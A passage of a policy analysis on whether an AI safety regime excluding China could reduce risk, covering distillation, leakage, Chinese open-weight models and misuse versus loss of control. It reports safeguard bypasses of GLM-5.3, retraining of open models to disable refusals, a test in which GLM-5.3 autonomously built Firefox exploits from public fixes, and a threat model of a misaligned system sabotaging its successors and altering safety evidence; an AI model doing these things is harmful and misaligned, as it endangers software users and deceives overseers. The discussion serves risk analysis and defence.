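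American developers even distil Chinese models. Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, began fine-tuning its Inkling model on data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. This was lawful because Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5.

The effect of distillation is probably also shrinking. Reinforcement learning now contributes more of a model's final ability than it used to, so the student model's starting point matters less, and natolambert expects this to continue. He adds that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to serve as teachers. Since most of those are Chinese, a Chinese laboratory that lost access to Claude could learn from a domestic rival's model, though that model would be a weaker teacher and may itself have learned from Claude.

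Test scores cannot show how a laboratory gained an ability, because a model scores the same whether the ability came from its developer's research or from a rival's answers. SCSP makes this point about the narrowing gap on Epoch's capabilities index. The spread of hacking ability is more informative, because Z.ai's GLM-5.3 followed Mythos Preview by only about five months, and Z.ai could not buy Mythos Preview. Either Z.ai, a Chinese laboratory, developed the ability largely by itself, or it needed only the weaker public models and the knowledge that such an ability was possible. Both explanations suggest that withholding a model from sale delays the spread of an ability by months, not years.

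A better test of China's reliance on distillation is now under way. Anthropic reported in October that its new safeguards had cut the data available to distillers by 90% to 99%, according to EconoTimes. If distillation is the core of Chinese development, the next generation of Chinese models should arrive late or perform worse than expected. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 is already late, partly because of the safeguards, but tighter access to chips makes their effect hard to isolate. Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared on time in October, although Moonshot could have collected its data before the safeguards took effect. The safeguards may also fail. Chinese users kept their access through proxies and resellers after American companies first tightened their controls, according to a House committee report cited in ASIS's *Distillation AI Systems*.

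For now, it seems most plausible that Chinese laboratories depend substantially, but not entirely, on American models. Without those models to learn from, they would advance more slowly, especially in the fields where they are furthest behind. But they have the skills to continue, with less compute and more mistakes, and nothing in the evidence suggests that they would stop at the leaders' level. Members of a regime could count on a slowdown spreading partly to China, but the time gained would depend on how much of China's progress relies on American models.

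Secrecy would also keep useful safety knowledge from Chinese laboratories. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods, and a regime trying to reduce danger from outside would want the same. Members could publish their safety research and guard everything else, but safety research is hard to separate from the rest. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it, began partly as safety research and became one of the methods that made chatbots commercially useful.

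## Whether risky work would move to non-member states

If the leaders slowed down, Chinese laboratories would probably slow down too, though by less. But strict rules could also lead developers to move work from member states to places without such rules. OpenAI has used this as an argument against regulation. It warned that "regulatory arbitrage" would drive AI development to countries with minimal oversight, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper critical of such warnings. Climate economists call this effect leakage and have studied it for decades.

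### The measure that climate economists use

A regime's leakage rate is the increase in activity it causes outside its member states, divided by the reduction it achieves inside them. If a carbon tax cuts a country's emissions by 100 tonnes and raises emissions elsewhere by 25 tonnes, the rate is 25% and the world emits 75 tonnes less. A policy with a rate below 100% reduces total emissions, a rate of 100% only changes where they happen, and a higher rate increases them. Most of what Chinese laboratories do would go ahead with or without a regime, so it adds to the total risk but is not leakage.

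*Revisiting Carbon Leakage* (Misch and Wingender, 2021) estimated carbon leakage rates for 38 countries from how emissions and trade responded to energy prices between 2005 and 2015. The average was 25%. Rates were higher in small economies that trade a lot, such as Luxembourg (44%), and lower in China (14%) and the United States (7%). *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviewed 25 modelling studies and found rates from −8% to 90%, with an average of 27%. One model that Misch and Wingender cite produced rates of up to 130% under some assumptions, so a rate above 100% is possible in theory.

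A negative leakage rate means emissions also decrease outside the regime, for example because cleaner technology spreads. The equivalent in AI is follower dependence, where a slowdown by the leaders would partly slow China.

Carbon leakage falls as a climate regime covers more of the world. In the studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed, covering another 10% of global emissions lowered the leakage rate by almost five percentage points. In one of them, the European Union's leakage through lost competitiveness dropped from 28% to 3% if China joined its efforts. China matters so much in those models because of its huge energy-intensive industry. Its absence may matter less in AI, where the United States has most of the compute and China has about a tenth.

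Actual carbon schemes have caused less leakage than models predict. Chen and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on international trade, but they found that regulated firms put more of their new investment elsewhere. The AI counterpart would be a laboratory that stays in California and builds its next data centre abroad. This evidence is only mildly reassuring because Europe gave its vulnerable industries generous free allowances, so they had little reason to leave. A cap on training would cost an AI company far more.

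Misch and Wingender also mention leakage over time. Fossil fuel producers who expect a climate policy may extract more before it starts. Laboratories that expected a cap next year would have a similar reason to finish their largest training runs this year.

### What could leave, and what holds it

A frontier laboratory would find it hard to move its whole operation to a non-member state. It depends on chips whose sale the US government controls almost everywhere, and on investors, cloud providers and customers who are mostly in likely member states. Its home government could also forbid it to take its model weights abroad. The main reason to leave would be to build something the rules forbid, and the more valuable it is to build it first, the stronger that reason becomes. No frontier laboratory appears to have moved abroad to avoid safety rules, but few governments have imposed rules strict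 enough to give one a reason.

Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, raised $75 million in May 2025 in a round led by the American investor Benchmark. It then closed its Chinese offices and moved to Singapore, avoiding American limits on investment in Chinese AI by re-incorporating its parent company there, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). Meta bought Manus for more than $2 billion.

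In April 2026 Beijing blocked Manus's sale to Meta, although the firm had moved its legal home out of China. By June, early investors including Tencent were planning to buy Manus back, and the firm was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). Beijing also reportedly stopped Manus's founders from leaving the country. Democracies would struggle to do that, but their control of chips and markets gives them other ways to reach firms that relocate.

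Training runs are easier to move than firms, because engineers can manage a data centre in another country over the internet. Rules that bind a company wherever it trains would prevent this, but rules that apply only to data centres on members' territory would not. The main constraint on moving is again the supply of chips, while cheap electricity and quick building permits encourage it. According to Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest plan for a one-gigawatt data centre allows 12 months. A country that already had the chips could therefore offer an alternative site within a year. Finke recommends letting members withdraw from a treaty at four months' notice, so that they could stay ahead of such a country if it were outside the treaty. Leakage could then end the regime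 by prompting members to withdraw.

Individual researchers can move more easily still. High pay, family ties, confidentiality agreements and trade secret law discourage them from leaving the United States. Visas can also tie researchers to the country, but those who lose the right to stay may have to take valuable knowledge home. A regime that banned someone's line of work would give them a new reason to leave. MIRI warns that so few people can advance frontier AI that even a handful of moves would disproportionately help an outside programme. It suggests paying former AI developers to do safer research, alongside legal duties not to assist outsiders. The American chip controls of October 2022 are a precedent for rules that apply to people abroad. They barred US citizens and permanent residents from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips without a licence.

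The clearest leakage from the carbon schemes was in investment, but the American and Chinese governments already restrict investment in Chinese AI. Washington limits American investment there. In April, Beijing told promising AI firms to refuse American money unless they had approval, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *China's new investment rules impact overseas expansion* (Lim and Loo, 2026). *China red-chip crackdown forces IPO hopefuls to rethink offshore listings* (Li, 2026) reports that Beijing's scrutiny of foreign capital is also making companies dismantle the offshore ownership structures that Chinese technology groups have long used to list abroad. Investors who wanted to escape a regime's rules would find it much easier to fund a laboratory in the Gulf than in China.

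Customers can leave fastest, since switching providers may take minutes. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that severe limits on access would push demand into informal channels and towards providers outside Western rules. When Washington forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models in June 2026, the company could comply only by switching them off for everyone. It pointed out that rival systems could already reproduce the flagged vulnerability, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*. Malicious users could therefore have turned to those systems instead.

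Members can restrict access to their markets to keep customers from moving to providers in non-member states. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) explains that the EU's AI Act applies to providers abroad if they intend their systems' output for use in the Union, and MIRI proposes import bans on AI services from non-members. These measures can stop a hospital or a bank from buying an unregulated service. They do much less to stop people who want what regulated models refuse to give them, and those people have the strongest reason to switch.

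### Moves into China

China would be an unattractive destination for most of this work. An American laboratory that moved its training there would lose legal access to Nvidia's best chips and have to compete for others with firms that already have too few. The Manus affair is also a warning to founders that Beijing treats AI companies as strategic assets and may not let them leave again.

Know-how is the most likely thing to leak into China, because people can carry it. A growing number of AI researchers are already returning there, according to *The returnees* (Liu, 2026), although most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions still stay. Member states could do little once a researcher had left, even one from a project the regime had just stopped.

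A cap on training could also shift chips to non-member states by reducing demand among members. Carbon policies shift some emissions abroad this way, because when members burn less coal, its price falls and other countries burn more. Similarly, a cap could leave Nvidia with chips that its American customers no longer needed. Export controls would keep those chips out of China only while governments maintained them, and Washington has already agreed to allow H200 sales to China. A cap would give chipmakers another reason to lobby for such sales. The surplus might be modest, though, since laboratories could use spare chips to run models instead of training them.

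### Third countries

Developers have a stronger incentive to move risky work to countries that belong to neither side. In *Global Compute and National Security*, Egan (2025) describes non-democratic states with flexible regulation, capital and ready energy that want to build frontier-scale data centres quickly. She warns that, without safeguards, their compute could surpass that of the United States. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced an agreement with the United Arab Emirates that included plans for a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, far more than a single frontier training run needs. Saudi Arabia agreed to deals involving more than $80 billion of AI investment.

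Companies build data centres in the Gulf mainly for the electricity and the money, not to avoid AI safety rules, but the same advantages would help a country that wanted to attract companies trying to avoid such rules. Rules have already displaced construction in South-East Asia. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because of the power and land they use, and developers built across the strait in Johor, Malaysia, instead.

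The two sides' AI industries also meet in Singapore. *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies confirmed they supply advanced AI to the Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Tatlow and Feng, in *Explained*, describe "Singapore washing", in which mainland companies register in Singapore to obscure who runs and funds them. The practice has drawn new attention because of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia partner under scrutiny over possible breaches of chip controls. A regime that recorded only where companies were registered would miss much of this activity, just as the chip controls missed Chinese laboratories renting compute abroad.

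Members have far more influence over these countries than over China. The Gulf's plans depend on American chips, and the members could make each shipment conditional on the host applying the regime's rules. In January 2025, the Biden administration went much further and capped chip exports to most of the world. The Trump administration rescinded the cap before its effects could be seen, but Washington still uses its control over chip exports to require licences for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries.

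Egan cautions that relying too heavily on restrictions could alienate allies and encourage other supply chains. That danger is limited for now because Huawei cannot make enough chips even for China, but it would grow if the regime lasted into the 2030s. Offering countries something in return for joining might help, and MIRI suggests access to members' computing clusters for beneficial uses.

Small states may also prefer a large regime to acting alone. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes that Britain's limited market could expose it to "regulatory flight" if it regulated frontier AI. Similarly, small, open economies lose the most in the carbon estimates. Companies would find it harder to play Britain off against its neighbours if they all had the same rules.

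### When leakage would cancel the gain

A carbon regime stops helping only when 100% of the emissions it cuts move elsewhere, because a tonne does the same harm wherever it comes from. An AI project that moves may become more dangerous, since nobody checks it and the developers who leave are probably those least willing to accept checks. It may also become less dangerous, if it gets fewer chips and produces a weaker model. If each project that moves becomes three times as risky, the regime stops helping once a third of the work has moved.

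Suppose that laboratories in member states run 60 frontier projects a year, each with a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that Chinese laboratories add another 2 percentage points of risk. The total is about 8%, which is a slight overestimate because it simply adds the risks. The regime stops 40 of the 60 projects, and some of those start again outside it. These figures, like those in the earlier example, are invented, and they assume that Chinese laboratories' own work does not change.

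| Share of the 40 projects that move | Total risk if moved projects are as risky as before | Total risk if they are three times as risky |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 4.4% | 5.2% |
| 25% | 5.0% | 7.0% |
| 50% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 8.0% | 16.0% |

If moving to a non-member state doesn't change a project's risk, the regime reduces total risk unless every project moves. If moving triples a project's risk, the total is still below 8% when 25% of projects move, but when 50% move it is higher than it would be without the regime.

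Nobody has measured a leakage rate for AI. It would probably be low under a regime that required only testing and disclosure, because developers would have little reason to leave. A long cap on training would give them much more reason to leave, and the result would depend on whether members controlled the chips in third countries. If 40% of the stopped projects moved and became three times as risky, the total risk would rise to 8.8%, slightly more than with no regime. If half of the projects that moved had gone to countries that relied on members for chips, and members used that reliance to shut them down, the total would fall to 6.4%.

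## Chinese open-weight models and who can use them

Chinese laboratories publish the weights of most of their best models, and anyone can download them, so people may be able to get from these models what regulated models refuse to give them. This is the best evidence for premise 3, that what Chinese laboratories build endangers everyone. How far the premise holds depends on what it takes to run such a model, what people can do with it, and whether Chinese firms keep publishing weights.

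### What a developer gives up by publishing

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the power to log use, ban customers and withdraw the model. It also loses its classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers for danger. Only the refusals trained into the model remain, because the other safeguards depend on controlling access, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

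Those refusals are weak protection because attackers can train them away, and often don't need to. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time. None of those techniques worked against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, but The Decoder reported that UK AISI also found the safety measures of open models largely ineffective. CAISI was slightly more positive about the earlier GLM-5.2, calling its performance on safeguards and security mixed.

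Publication is also permanent. Z.ai could publish a safer version of GLM-5.3, but everyone who had downloaded the old one would keep it.

Safeguards on closed models fail too. The Decoder cites a study of terrorist groups bypassing the safeguards of commercial chatbots to plan attacks. But unlike the developer of an open-weight model, the company behind a closed model can shut the accounts and fix the weakness for every user at once.

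Anyone running a published model privately still needs enough chips to hold it in memory. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which fill 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, a common level of compression. That requires at least 35 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Renting them for two days at $2 to $3 per chip-hour would cost between $3,400 and $5,000, which a ransomware gang could afford but most individuals could not.

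Most people who use these models don't download the weights. They send requests to a hosting company, which may be the developer or an unrelated firm in another country, and the host could monitor those requests.

The hardware barrier also falls with time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the performance of frontier models within a year. If that still holds, an ability that needs a rack of data-centre chips today will be available on a good gaming computer in about a year.

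The qualities of open-weight models that worry regulators also attract legitimate users. A hospital can run one without sending its patients' records to anyone, and a security team can test its own systems without a provider blocking the work. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the company Graphistry called GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model it would recommend for security work of near-frontier quality. It also reports Russian-language forum posts about how easily users could bypass the model's limits.

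### What Chinese firms have published

The current run of Chinese open-weight releases began with DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes a series of open models from Chinese labs that came close to the leading American ones on much smaller budgets. By June 2026, at least seven Chinese developers were releasing capable open-weight systems, according to *Red Lines* (2026), a CNAS report.

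| Date | Model | Developer | Why it stood out |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | R1 | DeepSeek | Came close to the best American reasoning models |
| December 2025 | V3.2-Speciale | DeepSeek | First open model to reach gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems |
| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | Level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on Artificial Analysis's index, at a quarter of the price |
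| April 2026 | V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion parameters, under a licence that lets anyone alter and sell it |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, by CAISI's tests |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 2.8 trillion parameters, then the largest open-weight model |
| August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Could build complete cyberattacks on its own |
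| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | Strongest open-weight model in early December |

Chinese models accounted for 41% of Hugging Face downloads in the year to July 2026, more than any other country's, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Xinhua is a state news agency and was celebrating the figure, but the data comes from Hugging Face, an American company. Downloads are a poor measure of use because automated software often fetches the same file many times, and small models that run on ordinary computers attract a large share of the traffic. The 41% therefore reflects how popular Chinese models are with developers but doesn't measure how many people run the ones that could help with a serious attack.

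Developers also build on the models they download. Luong found that by March 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. Alibaba controls none of them, and most have had no safety testing.

### Why they publish

American laboratories keep their weights private largely to protect trade secrets that cost billions of dollars. Chinese firms have less reason to do so because they trail the leaders and have less to protect. They are also short of chips, so it helps if other companies run the models on their own hardware. Chinese consumers are less willing to pay for software, according to Luong, which makes foreign developers more valuable as customers. Many of those developers would hesitate to send their data to a server in China but will run a Chinese model on their own servers.

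Publishing models also speeds up their improvement, because users find faults, write supporting software and adapt the models to new tasks, and Chinese laboratories learn from the results. Luong leaves open whether China publishes by choice or because of a shortage of chips. If Chinese firms publish because they are behind, they may stop once they catch up, and a regime that uses chip controls to keep them behind may also keep them publishing.

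Beijing approves of open-weight models because they reduce China's dependence on foreign technology and, being free, help spread AI through the whole economy. Its "AI+" programme of August 2025 made that spread the main aim of policy. Local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by up to half.

Open models also serve Chinese diplomacy. Xinhua presented Kimi K3 as a way to close an "intelligence gap" for poorer countries and accused Western firms of creating an oligopoly. Access to Chinese models is a real benefit to countries that cannot afford American prices, and a regime that asked them to give up those models would have to offer something in their place.

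### What GLM-5.3 did with published security fixes

In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI tested what an attacker could do with a published Chinese model. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes the corrected source code for a security flaw before the update reaches users. During this interval, known as the patch gap, anyone who can work out the flaw from the correction can attack users who are still waiting for the update. Working out the flaw used to take rare expertise. Mozilla also describes the fixes as ordinary improvements, so an attacker first has to identify which changes fix security flaws.

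*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 did all of this without help. The researchers wanted to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, so they gave the model a version of Firefox, some simple tools and only the information that was public on the day that version was released. *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the model received one opening instruction, to look for fixes that had not yet shipped, and then chose its own targets and methods. Its goal was to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor doing anything but opening the page.

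GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions of Firefox that were current between 17 September and 26 October. Each success cost about $1,000 in compute. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours per version, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. Firefox has about 200 million users, and an attacker who could read their files could also steal saved passwords.

The $1,000 figure leaves out preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including early experiments and building a realistic offline test environment. An attacker starting from scratch would pay between the two figures for a first success and much less for later ones. One group could also do the preparation and sell the results to others.

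The researchers spent about another $100,000 trying the same approach against Google's Chrome, and it failed. They warn that better instructions or a stronger model might have succeeded. They expected Kimi K3.1 Pro to be stronger at this work, although Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from its training.

The test was also easier than a real attack, because the researchers attacked their own machines and did not have to lure victims to a page or avoid detection. The attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox relied on a separate, unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in the 27 October release, so similar attacks should now be harder. The researchers make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

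A closed model had done similar work a few months before. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos Preview had built eight working attacks from 18 recent Firefox fixes. The tests are not directly comparable, because Anthropic counted individual fixes and Epoch AI counted browser versions. Anthropic could decide who used Mythos Preview, whereas anyone can use GLM-5.3.

Epoch AI paid companies to host the model, so it did not need to run it privately. No provider, including Z.ai itself, refused a request or raised an alarm. The researchers had described the task as a security exercise but otherwise behaved as a real attacker would. The providers could have intervened, so some of the danger in this experiment came from lax hosting rather than from publication itself.

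### Signs that China may publish less

Some Chinese flagship models are closed. Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025, closed, and Baidu has done the same with ERNIE 5.0. But in 2026 Alibaba released an open version of Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters.

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities. When it announced the model in August, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and in the meantime gave access only to selected security partners (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, permanently require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Z.ai's delay gave defenders an extra two weeks, but the results from Anthropic and Epoch AI suggest that it did little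 to improve the safeguards.

The Chinese government has also begun to reconsider foreign access to the most advanced models. Officials had been discussing limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai since June. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* described options ranging from light registration to keeping the strongest future models inside China, and advised readers not to assume that future releases would be open.

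The draft that followed on 16 October was milder. It would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of controlled exports, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported. It would ban the export of some, including AI that writes and alters malicious software by itself. Others, including AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities, would need a licence. A general-purpose model would fall under the licence rule if it met any one of three conditions, which 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a Chinese magazine article, sets out:

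- training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

The draft rule would cover Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 because they exceed its size limit, and the smaller DeepSeek V4 Pro because it ranks in the top ten. But the draft exempts technology already in the public domain, so it would have almost no effect on the three open models. Only ERNIE 5.0, which is closed, would face the rule in full.

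Under the draft, future open releases would get automatic licences, which the commerce ministry said would be approved more or less on filing (央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026)). A closed model installed on a foreign customer's machines would need an ordinary licence. Publishing a powerful model would therefore be easier than installing it privately for one foreign customer, so if the draft affects firms' choices at all, it would push them towards publishing.

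China's draft AI export controls don't cover access through apps, websites and programming interfaces. A social media account linked to China's state broadcaster told companies they could continue selling abroad as usual, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026). The public could comment on the draft until 15 November, and exporters have to register transfers of the listed technologies until a final list takes effect.

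The draft would still give Beijing a legal way to stop a release, because officials can make an automatic licence discretionary by changing a rule. 央视新闻 quotes the ministry's concern that non-state groups could obtain AI for writing malicious software and use it against critical infrastructure, which suggests it might block models that make such attacks easier. Chinese hospitals and power grids could be attacked using any model a Chinese firm publishes, so Beijing has a reason for restraint whether or not it joins a regime.

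### What a regime could do from outside

A regime could not remove weights that are already public, but it could make them harder to get and use, reduce the reward for publishing more, or prepare for attackers who have them.

Rules for hosting services would cover the most people. Hugging Face is based in New York, and many companies that host Chinese models operate in likely member states. A regime could require hosts to test the models they offer, screen requests, and verify the identity of customers who want help with hacking. Epoch AI's experience suggests that there is a lot of room for improvement. It also shows why screening is difficult, since legitimate security teams make the same requests as attackers. Requiring customers to register, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do, would handle this better than filtering requests.

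These hosting rules would stop casual misuse but only inconvenience organised criminals, who could move to a host outside the regime or rent chips and install the model themselves. Members could make cloud companies check large customers, but no hosting rule would hinder a government with its own data centres. Blocking downloads from Hugging Face would achieve even less, because Chinese sites offer the same files and existing copies would keep circulating.

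**Procurement bans** would stop governments and regulated industries from using Chinese models. They might be sensible if a ministry fears hidden faults in a model it relies on, but they would do almost nothing about catastrophic misuse, because attackers would ignore them. They would also be hard to apply. Qwen has more than 100,000 derivatives, so an official might struggle to tell whether an American company's product contained a Chinese model. Defenders would also lose some cheap tools.

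A regime could go further and punish the companies that publish the models, but the American record is discouraging. In January 2025 Washington put Z.ai on its Entity List, which restricts what American firms can sell to listed companies, and Z.ai went on to publish GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. It might work better to offer access to members' markets to any firm that lets outsiders test its models before publishing them. That would appeal most to companies with large foreign sales, such as Alibaba, but only if they valued those sales more than the freedom to publish, and Beijing would have to allow it.

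Faster defences look the most promising because they work against any attacker and need no cooperation from China. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to install, moving them from test versions to the public sooner, and not releasing several at once if an attacker could combine the bugs they fix. Firefox and Chrome now update every week. If a fix becomes public a week before it ships and an attacker needs two days to exploit the bug, users are exposed for five days. To beat the fastest attempt in the study, Mozilla would have to ship a fix within about 12 hours of making it public, and users would still have to install the update.

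Keeping source code secret would not be enough, because in Anthropic's tests Mythos Preview also built complete attacks from Windows fixes, for which no source code is available. Defenders who can't update quickly may need to block attacks before they reach the faulty program. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) discusses this technique, called virtual patching, among other proposals.

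The leaders' models can help if defenders get them first. In April 2026, after gaining access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox, compared with about 420 over the previous 14 months (CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*). Mozilla argues in *The zero-days are numbered* that this favours defenders in the long run, because attackers used to benefit from flaws that only months of expert work could find, and they lose that advantage if machines can find them all with little effort.

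The transition could still be dangerous. In June, notable organisations published about 1,550 serious software flaws, more than three times the highest monthly total before Mythos Preview, according to Epoch AI (2026). Attackers can study the fix for each flaw, and many hospitals and small firms are slow to install updates. This kind of defence also suits software much better than biology, where nobody can send out a weekly update against a new pathogen.

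### Members' own open models

American firms also publish weights, and these are as impossible to recall as Chinese ones. Meta published the weights of its Llama models for years, and DeepSeek built some of the smaller versions of R1 on them. Amazon's Ergo is open too.

For now, banning the regime's members from publishing powerful models would do little to limit what attackers can obtain, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. The claim that a regime without China would be futile is therefore largely right about this one rule. A limit on publication reduces the capabilities available to everyone only if it binds whoever publishes the strongest model.

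That could change quickly. If Beijing used its new licences to keep the best models at home, American models would become the strongest that anyone could download, and a rule among members would matter much more. Bessent wants American firms to release more open-weight models to compete with Chinese ones. If they succeeded, the regime's own members would decide how capable a model any attacker could have, and an agreement with China would no longer be enough to lower that level.

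## Why misuse and loss of control differ in how far a partial regime can contain them

A powerful open-weight model from China weakens members' defences against misuse, because attackers can use it instead of the members' own models. It has much less effect on whether a laboratory in California can control the systems it builds. AI companies already separate these two risks, although people who call a regime without China futile often treat them as one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the policy that determines when the company must add protections, lists one set of safeguards against malicious users and another against misaligned models.

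### Misuse depends on the least guarded model

How capable a model must be before its misuse becomes dangerous depends on the task. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold where a model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. That threshold does not rise when better models appear. A terrorist whose model is already above it gains little from having the best one, so it hardly matters which developer reaches the threshold first.

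Misuse risk depends on whether any model above the threshold is available without effective safeguards. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an attacker tries five regulated models in turn, and each has a 1% chance of giving the help they want. The chance that at least one does is about 4.9%, and it falls to 0.5% if stricter rules cut each model's failure rate to 0.1%. But if the attacker can remove the safeguards from a sixth model, the chance is close to 100% either way. One open release outside the regime can therefore undo the members' work, which economists call a weakest-link problem.

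Companies apply the same reasoning to themselves. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards in a field if a rival has released a comparably dangerous system without them. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic used to promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, arguing that the developers with the weakest protections would otherwise set the pace. Both companies have a commercial interest in this argument. A regime could forbid its members to relax their safeguards, but every firm that had to pay for them would make the same complaint.

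Biology may be where outside models are closest to the leaders. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested the model's practical knowledge and troubleshooting skills for dangerous laboratory work. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model, and that models from DeepSeek and Moonshot performed comparably. The models were therefore similar on this test, but a good score on written questions does not show that a novice could carry out the work with a model's help, so the result does not establish that any of them was above Anthropic's threshold.

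Many people could cause harm by misusing a model, and not all of them need to know how to remove its safeguards themselves. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have already retrained thousands of open-weight language models specifically to disable their safeguards. Models from outside the regime can also weaken the protections on members' own models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may be able to use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, which are harder to study directly because their developers monitor and control access.

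### What the members' lead is still worth

Even so, the members' safeguards keep attackers from using abilities that no outside model has yet, which gives defenders time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) adds that better training methods that let smaller developers catch up also improve the leaders' models. By the time others have a dangerous ability, the leaders have stronger models, and more copies of them, to use in defence.

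OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window" in cybersecurity, a brief period when defenders can find and fix weaknesses before attackers widely have the same tools. This head start helps against hacking because once a company fixes its easiest flaws, an attacker needs a more capable model to break in. A model that was dangerous in the spring may therefore be much less dangerous by the autumn.

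Defence is slower in biology. The 2023 paper notes, for example, that a very capable protein predictor might still not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Amodei raised a similar worry about pandemics, writing that capable models might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. A lead of several months could therefore be enough to protect most users of a web browser but far too short to develop, manufacture and distribute a vaccine.

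Members could gain a little more time by withholding a dangerous ability, since Chinese laboratories learn partly from the leaders. The delay ends once one of those laboratories publishes a model with that ability. After that, the members' safeguards stop only attackers who can't run the published model or don't try to.

### Loss of control starts where capability is newest

The danger of losing control of an AI system depends on how far its abilities exceed its developer's capacity to notice, understand and correct what it is doing, so no fixed level of ability makes a system uncontrollable. The same model could be safe in one laboratory and dangerous in another. The danger is probably greatest when an ability is new, because nobody has yet studied how systems with that ability behave.

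The risk of losing control also begins before release. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before deployment once a model reaches "High" capability in a dangerous field, and during development once it reaches the next level, "Critical". In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model at the Critical level for hacking. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. An outsider would have to steal Astra or gain access to it to misuse it, but OpenAI's own researchers have to run it to test it.

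Anthropic's policy also places the near-term risk of AI sabotage mainly inside the major AI companies. These companies use their own systems heavily, and a misaligned system there could influence how its successors are trained and alter the evidence about its own safety.

Only the few organisations that build the newest systems can trigger a loss of control, and for now the leading ones are American. If Chinese laboratories are three to eight months behind, then for the first few months only laboratories in likely member states will have reached a new level of capability. If the United States joined, the regime's rules would therefore cover those laboratories at the most dangerous time. This is the best reason to think that a regime without China could substantially reduce the risk of catastrophe.

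### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

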